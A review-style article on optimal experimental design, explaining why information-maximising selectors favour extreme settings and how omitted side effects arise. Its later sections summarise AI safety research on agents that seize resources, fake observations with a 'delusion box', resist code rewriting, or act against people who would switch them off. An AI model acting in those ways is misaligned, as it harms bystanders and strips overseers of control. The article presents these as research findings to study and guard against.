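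Anyone who repeats the test should record the settings the selector picks. Bånkestad and colleagues also plotted the average score at each distance from the boundary, and the curves were nearly flat even for criteria that strongly favored certain distances. A selector runs only the highest-scoring candidate, so a small difference in which settings score highest can decide nearly every choice. The researchers then compared the test with ordinary use, on three standard test functions with kernels fitted to the data, and the selectors chose settings where the profiles predicted.

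They also tried to repair the model with a mirrored kernel, which treats each past experiment as if it were also reflected across every boundary. In the dial example, this lowers the variance at the ends from 0.63 to 0.35 and raises it in the middle from 0.36 to 0.41, so the selector would switch to the middle. The repair was much less effective on randomly scattered experiments. It removed 7% of the excess choices within 0.05 of the boundary in two dimensions, 12% in three, 15% in four and 28% in six. A reflection adds no new data, and there is nothing nearby to reflect where no experiment lies near an edge. The result still supports the geometric explanation, because restoring part of the missing neighbourhood moved the choices in the predicted direction. The inflated variance can also make boundary settings harder to certify as safe.

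Jarl and colleagues correct the score rather than the predictive model. They calculate how uncertain each location is, on average, after an evenly spread set of experiments, and lower the scores of locations whose position alone makes them uncertain. This gave more accurate reconstructions than the farthest-point rule on all 18 of their test problems. They then added a step that uses the readings to run more experiments where the estimated function changes quickly. On one two-dimensional function, the full method cut the accumulated error by 44.5% relative to the farthest-point rule, compared with 7.4% for the boundary correction alone. The extra step helped less in higher dimensions, where the readings are too sparse to show where the function is steep. In a physical system, though, a steep region could be the approach to a failure, so a selector with this step can move away from the boundary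 and still move toward a failure.

### When the goal is the best setting

Many automatic laboratories search for the setting with the best result using *Bayesian optimisation*, which scores each setting by combining its predicted result with the uncertainty about it. The uncertainty part can also favour settings near the boundary. In a two-dimensional test by Bånkestad and colleagues, one such rule made 48% of its choices near the boundary after five initial readings and 40% after ten. After 25, the share was 15%, about what chance would give, because the predictions had become informative enough to outweigh the uncertainty.

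In *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization*, Bånkestad and Sjölund (2026) built an artificial landscape with several dips of the same shape in different parts of a cube, one deeper than the rest. They gave the uncertainty term a large weight and looked at the first five choices in three dimensions. Corner regions filled 2.5% of the cube but received 60% of these choices, while the interior filled 35% and received 2%. Moving the deepest dip didn't change the pattern. They then compared the ordinary rule with three rules that reweight the uncertainty to counter its bias toward the boundary.

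| Location of the deepest dip | Runs in which the ordinary rule reached it | Runs in which the three reweighted rules reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 83% | 17–33% |
| Edge | 53% | 12–35% |
| Face | 22% | 28–50% |
| Interior | 19% | 50–69% |

The preference for corners is therefore useful when the best setting is in a corner. Bånkestad and Sjölund object that users usually inherit it from the model without choosing it. They found that the differences between the rules became negligible when they reduced the weight on uncertainty enough.

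A scale's boundaries can be arbitrary. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot pushes an object, and one of the settings is an angle. The two ends of the angle's scale describe the same physical pose, but the model treats them as opposite edges, and the ordinary rule spent many trials at the boundaries. Anyone reviewing a selector's choices should check what each end of a scale means physically before treating it as a strong intervention.

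Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?*, measured how much the early trips to the corners slow a search. They searched a three-dimensional grid of 1,331 settings for the best one, using a model with exactly the right kernel, and varied the number of random experiments run before the selector took over. The search took about 94 experiments in total with one random start, about 76 with 16, and about 81 with 35. Scattered early readings lower the uncertainty near the corners, so the selector is less likely to visit them. Cheon and colleagues don't prove that the corners cause the whole difference, but the individual searches they plotted did visit distant corners first and turn inward later.

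*Thompson sampling*, a popular method, behaved differently. It draws one random function that fits the data so far and tries that function's best setting, which is usually in the interior. Its cost barely depended on the number of random starts but was higher overall in these tests. A laboratory that wants to avoid early extremes can do so at lower cost by starting with many scattered experiments, provided someone has checked those settings too.

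### Learning the parameters or improving the predictions

Many learned models, including neural networks, have no simple formula for posterior variance. A program can instead compare many plausible versions of the model. If the versions make confident but conflicting predictions for an input, a label for that input would show which are wrong. The score that measures this disagreement is called BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, and it equals the expected information gain about the model's parameters.

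David MacKay suggested this score for choosing training data in 1992, under the name "total information gain". His paper *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* derives three criteria, each for a different choice of what to gain information about. He warns in the abstract that all three assume the candidate models include the true one, and that this assumption "may prove to be their main weakness".

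Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues found a second weakness in BALD (*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, 2023). In a two-dimensional classification task, BALD chose 50 inputs to label from a pool of 100,000. It tended to pick inputs at the extremes of the space, whether or not they mattered for the task, and the resulting classifier was less accurate than one trained on random inputs. BALD did worse with larger pools because they contained more strange inputs.

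They also constructed an example in which the parameter information grows without limit but is useless for the predictions the experimenter wants. The model is a Gaussian process with kernel exp(−r²) and noise variance 1, and the experimenter wants predictions only between 0 and 1. The experimenter takes M readings, at M, 2M and so on up to M². With M = 10, the readings at 10, 20 and so on up to 100 are so far apart that each gives half a bit about the function in its own neighbourhood, for a total of 5 bits. But the correlation between the response at 1 and the response at 10 is e⁻⁸¹, or about 10⁻³⁵, so the readings provide practically no information about the range of interest. As M grows, this information shrinks to zero, even though the total information about the function goes to infinity.

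Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore proposed expected predictive information gain, the same criterion that stayed away from the boundary in the selection-profile test. The experimenter first specifies a *target distribution*, which describes the inputs where predictions will matter. The score of a candidate x is then

EPIG(x) = average over target inputs x* of I(y; y* | x, x*)

where y is the reading at x and y* is the outcome at x*. In the example above, a reading at 100 would score almost zero. MacKay's 1992 criteria had included a forerunner, which averaged the information about predictions at a fixed set of inputs.

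In tests on telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, the new score matched or beat BALD. In a set of image tests, its advantage was largest when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and the pool contained all ten digits. It also performed well when the researchers used random inputs from the pool as a stand-in for the target distribution.

The criterion keeps the selector from wasting effort on remote inputs that have little to do with the wanted predictions, but it doesn't steer the selector away from remote inputs that inform them. In the original dial model, one slope determines the response at every strength. If the experimenter cares only about predictions at strength 1, a reading at strength 1 has an expected predictive information gain of 0.21 bits, and a reading at strength 10 has 0.49 bits. The selector therefore still turns the dial to its maximum.

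The score also doesn't account for side effects. The target distribution specifies where the experimenter wants good predictions, not where it is acceptable to experiment. If a hospital includes overdoses in the target distribution because it wants to predict their effects on patients, the experiment with the highest score can be one that gives a patient an overdose.

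## When the most informative experiment is moderate

In the dial model, a stronger push always gives more information, because the response grows in proportion to the push while the noise stays the same. If the response levels off or the noise grows fast enough, the best setting can be well inside the permitted range.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

Suppose an engineer wants to know how hard a blow must be to set off a type of detonator. The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 22 units, and the device always fires above it and never below. A test at 22 is certain to fire, so it gives no information. A test at 20 fires with probability 10/11 and gives 0.44 bits. A test at 11 fires with probability 1/2 and gives one bit, the most that a yes-or-no outcome can give.

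Real devices vary, so the probability of firing rises gradually along an S-shaped curve. In the logistic model this probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = a + bx and x is the strength of the blow. The information from each test is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero at both extremes. *On the number of support points of maximin and Bayesian optimal designs* (Braess and Dette, 2007) shows that if the engineer already knows how steep the curve is and wants to find only its midpoint, the best plan is to run every test at the midpoint.

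To estimate both a and b, the engineer needs tests at two strengths. With half the tests at z and half at −z, the determinant of the information matrix is proportional to the square of z × p(1 − p). Moving the two strengths apart increases z but reduces p(1 − p), and the product peaks where z × tanh(z/2) = 1, which gives z = 1.54. The device fires with probability 0.82 at z = 1.54 and 0.18 at z = −1.54. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* uses the equivalence theorem to confirm that this design is D-optimal. Tests at z = ±5 would be only 15% as efficient, so the engineer would need almost seven times as many tests for the same precision.

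The optimal points differ for other curves. Karvanen et al., in *Experimental Designs for Binary Data in Switching Measurements on Superconducting Josephson Junctions*, use a curve that approaches 1 faster than it leaves 0, and their two points have response probabilities of about 0.23 and 0.93. Some curves need three points, according to *D-optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies* (2022). An interior optimum depends on how quickly the information falls. *D-Optimal and Nearly D-Optimal Exact Designs for Binary Response on the Ball* (2023) requires it to fall faster than 1/z², and the logistic curve easily meets this condition because its information falls exponentially.

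A moderate experiment is the most informative only if the permitted range is also wide enough to reach the flat parts of the curve, where the outcome is nearly certain. Tong and colleagues analysed an old experiment on plum-tree cuttings that were 6 or 12 centimetres long and planted either at once or the following spring. Survival ranged from 13% to 65% across the four combinations, so none made the outcome nearly certain. If the estimates from that experiment are about right, the best follow-up uses only the same four combinations, with no intermediate lengths or planting dates.

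With two settings, the probabilities can be moderate even when one setting is extreme. In one example from *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, both settings run from −1 to 1 and z = 2 + 2x₁ + 2x₂. The D-optimal design has four points with probabilities of 0.19 or 0.81, and each point has one setting at −1, the lowest value allowed, and the other at ±0.74.

The engineer also has to guess the steepness before planning the tests, and underestimating it leads to tests that are too extreme. If the guess for b is 0.5 and the true value is 2, the outcomes of the planned tests are almost certain, and the plan is less than 6% as efficient as the best one.

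### Sensitivity testing

Engineers deal with this problem by choosing each test based on the results so far. *Revisiting the Langlie procedure* (2024) describes *sensitivity testing* as experiments on how readily a system breaks, fractures or explodes under a stimulus, usually with one unit per trial. Barry Neyer published the widely used Neyer test in 1994. *Gonogo* (Roediger, 2020) documents free software for the Neyer test and a later relative, 3pod. It also recounts how a US military standard for fuzes came to include such statistical methods in 2009.

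The Neyer test starts by searching for the region where the outcome is uncertain. To fit the curve, the engineer needs at least one unit that fires at a lower level than one that fails. A program then fits the curve, finds the level that would most increase the determinant of the information matrix, and refits after each result.

3pod uses the same D-optimal stage. In a run simulated by Roediger, the engineer first guessed that the average threshold was between 0 and 22. The first two tests were at 5.5 and 16.5. By the eighth test, one unit had fired at 11.0 and another had failed to fire at 11.6. The next six tests, which were D-optimal, were all between 9.2 and 12.3. The final stage used 15 tests to find the level at which 90% of units fire, all between 11.7 and 12.9.

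These moderate levels can still lead to severe outcomes. Under the D-optimal design for a logistic curve, half the units respond on average. If the response is the death of an animal in a toxicity study, the most informative design kills about half the animals.

### Decay and saturation

Measurements on a continuous scale can also be uninformative at the extremes. Suppose the fraction of a drug left in the blood after t hours is exp(−θt), and the measurement noise is constant. Whatever θ is, the fraction is 1 at time zero and close to 0 after a very long time. The information about θ is proportional to t²exp(−2θt), which peaks at t = 1/θ, when 37% of the drug remains. If θ is 0.1 per hour, the best time is 10 hours. A sample at 5 hours has 68% as much information, one at 20 hours has 54%, and one at 50 hours has less than 1%.

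When more quantities are unknown, the D-optimal design again includes samples at one or both ends of the permitted time range. If the instrument has an unknown background reading, the design takes half the samples at time zero and half at 1/θ. If the starting amount is also unknown, it uses time zero, the latest permitted time and one time in between.

Uncertainty about θ can have a similar effect. Braess and Dette scale time so that the latest permitted sample is at 1. When θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10, taking every sample at 0.18 gives the best average performance. Splitting the samples between 0.14 and 0.77 protects against the worst case. If the upper limit for θ rises to 50, the design that protects against the worst case has 23% of its samples at 0.97, almost the latest time allowed.

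How the experimenter averages also matters. Overstall (2020), in *Properties of Fisher information gain for Bayesian design of experiments*, studies a score that averages the Fisher information itself rather than its logarithm, as the usual scores do. In a drug example with a 24-hour limit, the best design under this score takes every sample at 24 hours. For an elimination rate in the middle of the assumed range, the best time to measure the rate is about 17 hours, but slow rates contribute more to the average and make the chosen time later. Samples at a single time also can't separate the two rates in the model, so the design fails at its purpose.

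Enzyme reactions speed up as the experimenter adds more of the starting material, called the substrate, and then level off. The standard Michaelis–Menten model gives the reaction rate at concentration x as

rate = Vx/(K + x)

where V is the maximum rate and K is the concentration that gives half of it. Let c = x/(K + x), the fraction of the maximum rate that the reaction reaches. With half the runs at each of two concentrations, the determinant is proportional to the square of c₁c₂(c₂ − c₁), where c₂ is the larger fraction. This always grows with c₂, so one concentration belongs at the maximum. For a given c₂, it is largest when c₁ is half of c₂.

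With K = 1 and a maximum concentration of 10, c₂ is 10/11 and c₁ is 5/11, a concentration of 0.83. The D-optimal design therefore puts half the runs at 0.83 and half at 10. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (Yang and Stufken, 2009) proves more generally that for any plan, there is a plan that uses only two concentrations, one of them the maximum, and is at least as good by all the usual criteria.

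If the experimenter wants to estimate only K, the inner concentration moves to 0.60 and gets about 70% of the runs, according to a formula in *Optimal designs for enzyme inhibition kinetic models* (2017). The upper concentration stays at the maximum. According to *Bayesian D-optimal designs for error-in-variables models* (2016), this is true even when the concentrations contain errors. Levelling off therefore makes some runs moderate but doesn't remove the extreme ones.

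### Noise that grows with strength

A strong push can also make the measurement worse, for example by shaking the instrument. If the noise at strength x has variance v(x), the dial gives

Expected information gain at x = ½ log₂(1 + x²/v(x)) bits

The table compares constant noise with two kinds that grow. In both of the growing cases, the variance has doubled by x = 5.

| Strength x | Gain if v = 1 (bits) | Gain if v = 1 + (x/5)² (bits) | Gain if v = 1 + (x/5)⁴ (bits) |
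|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 1.46 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 2.20 | 1.39 |
| 20 | 4.32 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

When the variance grows as x², the gain levels off just below 2.35 bits but never falls. The selector still picks the strongest permitted setting, although raising the strength from 10 to 20 adds only 0.11 bits. When the variance grows as x⁴, the gain peaks at x = 5 and then declines, because beyond that point a 1% increase in strength raises the noise variance by more than 2%.

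The same threshold applies when the instrument has an unknown zero error. Suppose the dial runs from 1 to 10 and the variance is proportional to xᵏ. A result from Yang and Stufken implies that it is best to measure at both ends when k is between 0 and 2. For larger k, one point stays at 1, and the D-optimal position of the other is k/(k − 2), if that is below 10. For k = 3 the two points are 1 and 3, and for k = 4 they are 1 and 2.

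However, noise that grows with the response can make a design more extreme if the response levels off. In *Impact of the error structure on the design and analysis*, Yousefi and Müller (2021) planned enzyme experiments that varied the concentrations of a substrate and of an inhibitor that slows the reaction. The designs for estimating the parameters included interior points when they assumed noise of constant size, but every design went to the corners of the region when they assumed noise proportional to the reaction rate.

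In the one-substrate example, proportional noise makes the errors small when the reaction is slow, so very low concentrations become informative. The determinant is then proportional to the square of 1/(K + x₁) − 1/(K + x₂), which is largest when the two concentrations are as far apart as possible. If the permitted range is 0.02 to 10, the best lower concentration drops from 0.83 to 0.02, while the upper one stays at 10.

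Assuming the wrong kind of noise makes an experiment less efficient, and the worse mistake is to assume proportional noise when the noise is really constant. The design at 0.02 and 10, which assumes proportional noise, then has an efficiency of 8%, so it needs about twelve times as many runs as the best design. The design at 0.83 and 10, which assumes constant noise, has an efficiency of 51% if the noise is really proportional. Yousefi and Müller also found that constant noise is a much safer assumption for an experimenter who is unsure.

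### Fitting the wrong shape

The D-optimal design for a straight line is best only if the truth is a straight line. George Box and Norman Draper asked what happens otherwise in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design* (1959). Suppose the true response is a + bx + cx² on the range from −1 to 1, but the experimenter fits a line, with half of N runs at −z and half at z. On average, the fitted line differs from the truth at x by c(z² − x²). Averaged over the range, the squared error of the predictions is

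(σ²/N)(1 + 1/(3z²)) + c²(z⁴ − 2z²/3 + 1/5)

The left-hand term comes from noise and is smallest when the runs are at the ends, ±1. The right-hand term is the squared *bias*, the error that would remain however many runs the experimenter made. The squared bias is smallest when z² = 1/3, which puts the runs at about ±0.58. Moving the runs there from ±1 raises the noise term by half but cuts the squared bias to a sixth.

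The best compromise depends on the size of the curvature c relative to the noise. With ten runs, the ends remain best until c reaches about 0.16σ. At c = 0.39σ, the best pair is ±0.79. At c = 1.4σ, noise and bias contribute equally to the error, and the best pair is ±0.62, close to the position that minimises bias alone. Box and Draper concluded that experimenters should usually give bias more attention than noise.

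Splitting the runs equally among −0.71, 0 and 0.71 gives the same bias and the same average noise term as using ±0.58. The middle runs also show whether the response is curved, which runs at only two settings can't do.

A selector that assumes a straight line will choose ±1 whatever the value of c, because its score has no term for c. Prediction-based information gain has the same limitation because it is computed from the same model. Overstall shows that the problem can be serious even when the model includes the curve. For linear models, maximizing the average Fisher information places every run at the extremes of the region. If a setting's range is symmetric about zero, its squared term then has the same value in every run, and the experimenter can't separate the curvature from the baseline.

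Spreading the runs out doesn't have to reduce efficiency much. *A study on the optimal design of isothermal experiments in predictive microbiology* describes a plan that uses four measurement times to estimate four features of a bacterial growth curve that levels off. An earlier plan that gave equal weight to each of its own times was only 14–20% less efficient.

### Telling theories apart

The best setting for distinguishing two theories is the one where their predictions differ most compared with the noise. Suppose one theory predicts that the response to a dial setting x is x, and the other predicts x²/10. Both predict 0 at x = 0 and 10 at x = 10, so a reading at either end can't distinguish them. Between those ends, the predictions differ most at x = 5, by 2.5 units. With a noise variance of 1, a reading there typically multiplies the odds in favour of the true theory by about 23.

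The ends are uninformative here only because the theories happen to agree there. If the rival theory is that the response levels off as 10(1 − e^(−x/10)), the gap between the predictions grows all the way to the maximum, x = 10, so the best test is there.

The enzyme study by Yousefi and Müller compares two theories of how an inhibitor works. A *competitive* inhibitor blocks the place where the substrate binds, so enough substrate can overcome it. A *non-competitive* inhibitor can bind to the enzyme alongside the substrate and stops the reaction however much substrate there is. Without any inhibitor, the two theories give the same equation, and with a very large amount of it, both predict almost no reaction. Yousefi and Müller used a model that the statistician Atkinson had suggested in 2011, which combines the two theories through an extra parameter, λ, equal to 1 for competitive inhibition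 and 0 for non-competitive. They calculated the design that estimates λ most precisely.

The permitted concentrations went up to 30 for the substrate and 60 for the inhibitor. With constant noise and a planning value of λ = 0, the best design puts half of its runs at a substrate concentration of 3.9 and an inhibitor concentration of 17. With a planning value of λ = 1, it puts 51% of its runs at a substrate concentration of 7.1 and an inhibitor concentration of 8.3. Some of the other runs use the maximum substrate concentration, but none uses more than half of the maximum inhibitor concentration. With noise proportional to the reaction rate, both designs return to the corners of the permitted region, and for λ = 1, 48% of the runs use the maximum concentration of both substances.

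### A checklist

The following checks help an experimenter to predict whether a proposed experiment will be moderate:

1. For each unknown, work out how much the expected reading changes when the unknown changes slightly. Square this, divide by the noise variance, and plot the result over the permitted range. If only one unknown matters, the best setting is at the peak.
2. Repeat the plot for several plausible values of the unknowns. If the peak moves to an edge for some of them, the selector may go there too.
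3. Count the other unknowns, such as a zero error or a maximum rate. Each one can add runs at a limit even when the plot peaks in the middle.
4. Measure the noise at more than one strength. In a straight-line model with no other unknowns, the variance has to grow faster than the square of the strength before the best setting moves inside.
5. If the model's shape is in doubt, add the missing term or reserve some runs for the interior. The selector won't do this by itself.
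6. If the aim is to compare theories, fit each one to the existing data and plot the gap between their predictions, divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

The claim that the most informative experiments tend to be extreme is a theorem for models that are linear in each setting and have equal noise everywhere. For the common flexible models, it is a well-documented tendency, strongest when there is little data. When the response levels off, the claim often holds for only part of the design. It is usually false for a yes-or-no outcome with one setting and a wide range. No theorem covers every kind of experiment, so experimenters have to check whether the claim holds for their model.

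## Identifying the consequences that the criterion leaves out

An extreme setting does harm only if something outside the data depends on it. Pronzato's blood samples at the earliest and latest permitted times, for example, exposed the patient to no extra drug. The argument that information-seeking experiments cause side effects therefore needs more than a theorem about boundaries. It has four steps:

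1. A pure information score depends on the design only through the probabilities of the readings.
2. The selector runs the design with the highest score, which in many models has some settings at their limits.
3. Some of those settings also affect something that people care about.
4. The score has no term for that effect, so the selector accepts any amount of it in exchange for any gain in information.

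The first step is true by definition, and an experimenter can check the second by calculation. The third depends on how the harm is connected to the data.

When raising a setting increases both the signal and the harm, choosing the most informative experiment unintentionally increases the harm. For example, if a higher dose of a drug has a larger effect on blood pressure but also causes more nausea, the best dose for measuring the effect is also the one that causes the worst nausea.

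If a setting doesn't affect the measurements, all its values get the same score, and the choice depends on how the software breaks ties. Suppose the software also picks the hour for a loud engine test, and the hour has no effect on the measurements. If it takes the first of the tied candidates from a list that starts at 00:00, it will schedule every test at midnight. If small simulation errors break the ties instead, about a third of the tests will fall in the eight hours when the neighbours are asleep.

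Harm that spoils the data lowers the score if the model includes it. Suppose a machine has a chance q of breaking before it gives a reading at strength 10, but never breaks at strength 5. The expected gain is then (1 − q) × 3.33 bits at strength 10 and 2.35 bits at strength 5, so the selector switches to the gentler setting only when q exceeds 29%. Harm that occurs after the reading has been recorded doesn't change the score, as when a drug damages a patient's liver a week after the last blood sample.

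### A second dial with a small effect

Suppose the dial x runs from 0 to 1, and the machine has a second dial, w, with the same range. The second dial adds a tenth as much signal as the first:

y = θ(x + w/10) + noise

Turning up w also releases waste heat into a river, in proportion to w, while x has no side effect. With x at 1 and w at 0, the expected information gain is ½ log₂(1 + 1²), or 0.50 bits. With both at 1, it is ½ log₂(1 + 1.1²), or 0.57 bits. The expected gain keeps rising with w, so the selector sets w to its limit, which releases the maximum amount of heat into the river for an extra 0.07 bits. With w at 0, 121 runs would give the same precision as 100 runs with w at 1.

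Suppose the second dial added only a thousandth as much signal as the first. Turning it up would be worth just 0.0007 bits, but an exact calculation would still set it to its limit. If the dial slightly reduced the signal, the calculation would set it to 0, and the river would be safe by luck. If a program instead estimated the score by simulation, with 100 independent simulated readings for each candidate, the typical error in a score would be about 0.1 bits. This is more than the 0.07 bits at stake, so the position of w would depend partly on chance.

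Before anyone runs the experiment, a reviewer can look for such settings by returning each one in turn to its usual value and recomputing the score. Returning x to 0 lowers the score by 0.56 bits, but returning w to 0 lowers it by only 0.07, so even a modest side effect is a good reason to leave w at 0. This check only shows what each setting contributes to the data. Someone who knows the machine still has to point out that w heats the river.

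### Variables missing from the objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a more general version of the problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimises it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable.

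The word "often" is needed because some missing variables have no link to anything that the objective rewards. The hour of the engine test, for example, has no connection to the score, so nothing pushes it towards an extreme. A missing variable goes to an extreme when it is linked to something that the objective rewards. One setting may affect both, as with the waste heat, or both may draw on the same budget.

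*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* explains why asking for a moderate result may not solve the problem. An AI that maximises the number of widgets a factory makes would benefit from taking over the whole industry. An AI that aims for exactly 15 widgets could also benefit from such power, because random events affect production. The expected squared distance between the output and 15 is the variance of the output plus the squared difference between its average and 15. Ordinary management can bring the average to 15, but reducing the variance further takes more and more control over suppliers and anyone else who might interfere.

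An experiment selector can also raise the gain by reducing noise in the readings, just as it can with a stronger push. If it can switch off a building's ventilation to reduce vibration, limiting x to a moderate value won't stop it from doing so.

### When an omission becomes costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which an incomplete objective must eventually cause harm. They connected this to what Amodei and colleagues (2016) called "negative side effects", which arise when designers leave out features that seem irrelevant but turn out to matter.

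In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so the person can't have unlimited amounts of everything. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of the attributes and keeps improving the world by that measure.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective. That would improve its score, so the state could not have been final.

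Suppose a hospital laboratory divides ten hours of machine time between an experiment and routine blood tests. If each hour of the experiment yields one reading at strength 1, n hours give ½ log₂(1 + n) bits of information. The tenth hour adds only 0.07 bits, but a selector that maximises information still assigns it to the experiment, which leaves no time for the blood tests.

The lowest possible value is sometimes acceptable. If the laboratory's rules reserve six hours for blood tests, the patients may be fine. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off, whichever attributes the objective includes. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, if the attributes contribute separately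 to the person's welfare and each further increase in an attribute adds less welfare relative to the resources it uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The total is highest, at 20, when all four attributes are at 5. An algorithm that optimises only ad revenue and engagement quality ends with those two at 7.07 and the others at 0, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, the total value rose at first and then fell, and the same happened for every pair of attributes they tried.

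The theorem describes a robot that optimises indefinitely, whereas a selector with a fixed design region has to stop at the boundary, which can limit how far the omitted attributes fall. The theorem also depends on competition for resources, which hardly arises when choosing between two schedules for pointing the same telescope. A selector with wide limits and a shared budget comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

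Overoptimisation disappears from the model if the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, but this is difficult when nobody has a complete list. Alternatively, the person can replace the objective regularly, each time including the attributes that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes no resources and works slowly enough for the person to react. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the paper with others that discuss limiting optimisation power to reduce the risk from badly specified objectives.

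### Testing solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with particles in the stratosphere. A stronger test would give clearer data, but its side effects could reach the whole world. Robock, Bunzl and colleagues argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010) that the stratospheric method "cannot be tested in the atmosphere without full-scale implementation".

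MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, treated this as a question about signal and noise, where the noise is the climate's natural variability. The strength of a test is its *radiative forcing*, the change it makes to the energy the planet absorbs, in watts per square metre. Doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre. They ran twelve 500-year simulations on a UK Met Office climate model, varying the sun's brightness slightly in cycles of 2 to 64 years.

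They found that a decade-long test with about a tenth of the forcing of a carbon dioxide doubling could set a useful upper limit on the climate's response over several decades. Scientists could be 90% confident that the true response was no more than 1.5 °C above their estimate. This is a loose limit, since the model's response to a carbon dioxide doubling on that timescale is only 2.2 °C. Measuring the response to within 25% would take several decades, even with a forcing of up to 1 watt per square metre. If noise averages out as it does in the dial model, halving the forcing quadruples the time needed, so a 30-year test would take 120 years.

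A weak test can reveal the effects of a strong one only if the response grows in proportion to the forcing. In the simulations, the global average response was nearly proportional. Over about two thirds of the Earth's surface, the temperature change per watt from the weakest forcing was within 25% of that from a forcing four times as strong. Rainfall was less regular and harder to detect, especially in a single region. No short test could measure slow processes such as changes in ocean circulation. MacMynowski and colleagues therefore show that Robock and colleagues' claim is too strong, although a small test would leave important questions open.

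The schedule of the test has side effects too. A constant forcing is hard to distinguish from other slow changes in the climate, so MacMynowski and colleagues recommend switching it on and off, as engineers do with two-level signals when they study machines. But fast cycles disturbed rainfall more for each degree of temperature change. Over the Indian subcontinent, the disturbance per degree was six times as large with a 2-year cycle as with a 64-year cycle. A selector that scored tests only on information about global temperature would leave out this effect on the monsoon.

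MacMynowski and colleagues looked for the effect on rainfall but set aside other consequences, including ozone loss and the politics of a test. They also acknowledge that a test large enough for its effects to be detected globally is a deployment at reduced scale. If a selector could choose any forcing and duration to maximise information, it would choose the largest and longest, which would be a full deployment.

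### Selectors that plan ahead

A one-step selector doesn't count the data it will lose if the experiment breaks something. A *planner* scores a whole sequence of experiments, so an early breakage lowers the sequence's score.

Suppose a machine has two settings, 5 and 10, and the experimenter has time for two readings. Each attempt at 10 has a 20% chance of breaking the machine before it gives a reading.

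| Plan | Expected total gain (bits) | Chance of breaking the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 5, then 5 | 2.84 | 0% |
| 10, then 5 | 2.79 | 20% |
| 10, then 10 | 2.98 | 36% |
| 5, then 10 | 3.26 | 20% |

The one-step selector chooses 10 both times, because 10 has the higher expected gain at each step. The planner takes the gentle reading first and the strong one last, when breaking the machine would no longer prevent further data collection. Planning therefore protects the machine only while it is still needed for the experiment. If the strong setting injured a bystander and left the machine intact, the planner would also choose 10 both times.

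Planning several queries ahead may make little difference when no query can break anything. In Cohn's experiments, optimising a whole sequence of queries gave, on average, no measurable improvement over choosing them one at a time.

Planning can also make a selector more dangerous. A system that protects its access to data might act against people who want to switch it off, since that would end its access. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests a short planning horizon as one way to keep an AI from forming complex, dangerous plans. An engineer who follows this advice has to protect the equipment another way, because a one-step selector won't protect it.

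### Agents that seek knowledge

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered agents that plan with unlimited computing power and can use a "delusion box", a device that replaces an agent's observations with anything the agent chooses. They argued that agents seeking reward, a fixed goal or correct predictions would use the box to fake success. An agent seeking knowledge would not keep using it, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

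Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agents' code. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to prevent this, since it needs its intelligence to keep learning. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Most of their reasoning is informal, and they call their results "statements" and "arguments". They show that the agent would pursue real knowledge, as its designers intended, but they don't examine how that would affect anyone else.

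The 2011 agent could also mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever, as Orseau told Muehlhauser in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). The agent maximises the entropy of its observations, H(y | x), without subtracting H(y | θ, x), the part that comes from noise. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that noise distracts agents of this type.

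In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter corrected the flaw with an agent that maximises expected information gain. The gain from watching a detuned television is zero because the two entropies are equal. They showed that the agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids inescapable traps. Orseau's example of a trap is a place where the observations stay the same whatever the agent does.

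This makes the agent cautious only about its own supply of data, and it can avoid a trap only if it expects one. A medical experiment that kills a patient isn't a trap for the agent if it has plenty of other patients to study.

### Exploration that tries everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that a reward-seeking agent that explores thoroughly enough to be *asymptotically optimal* will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up.

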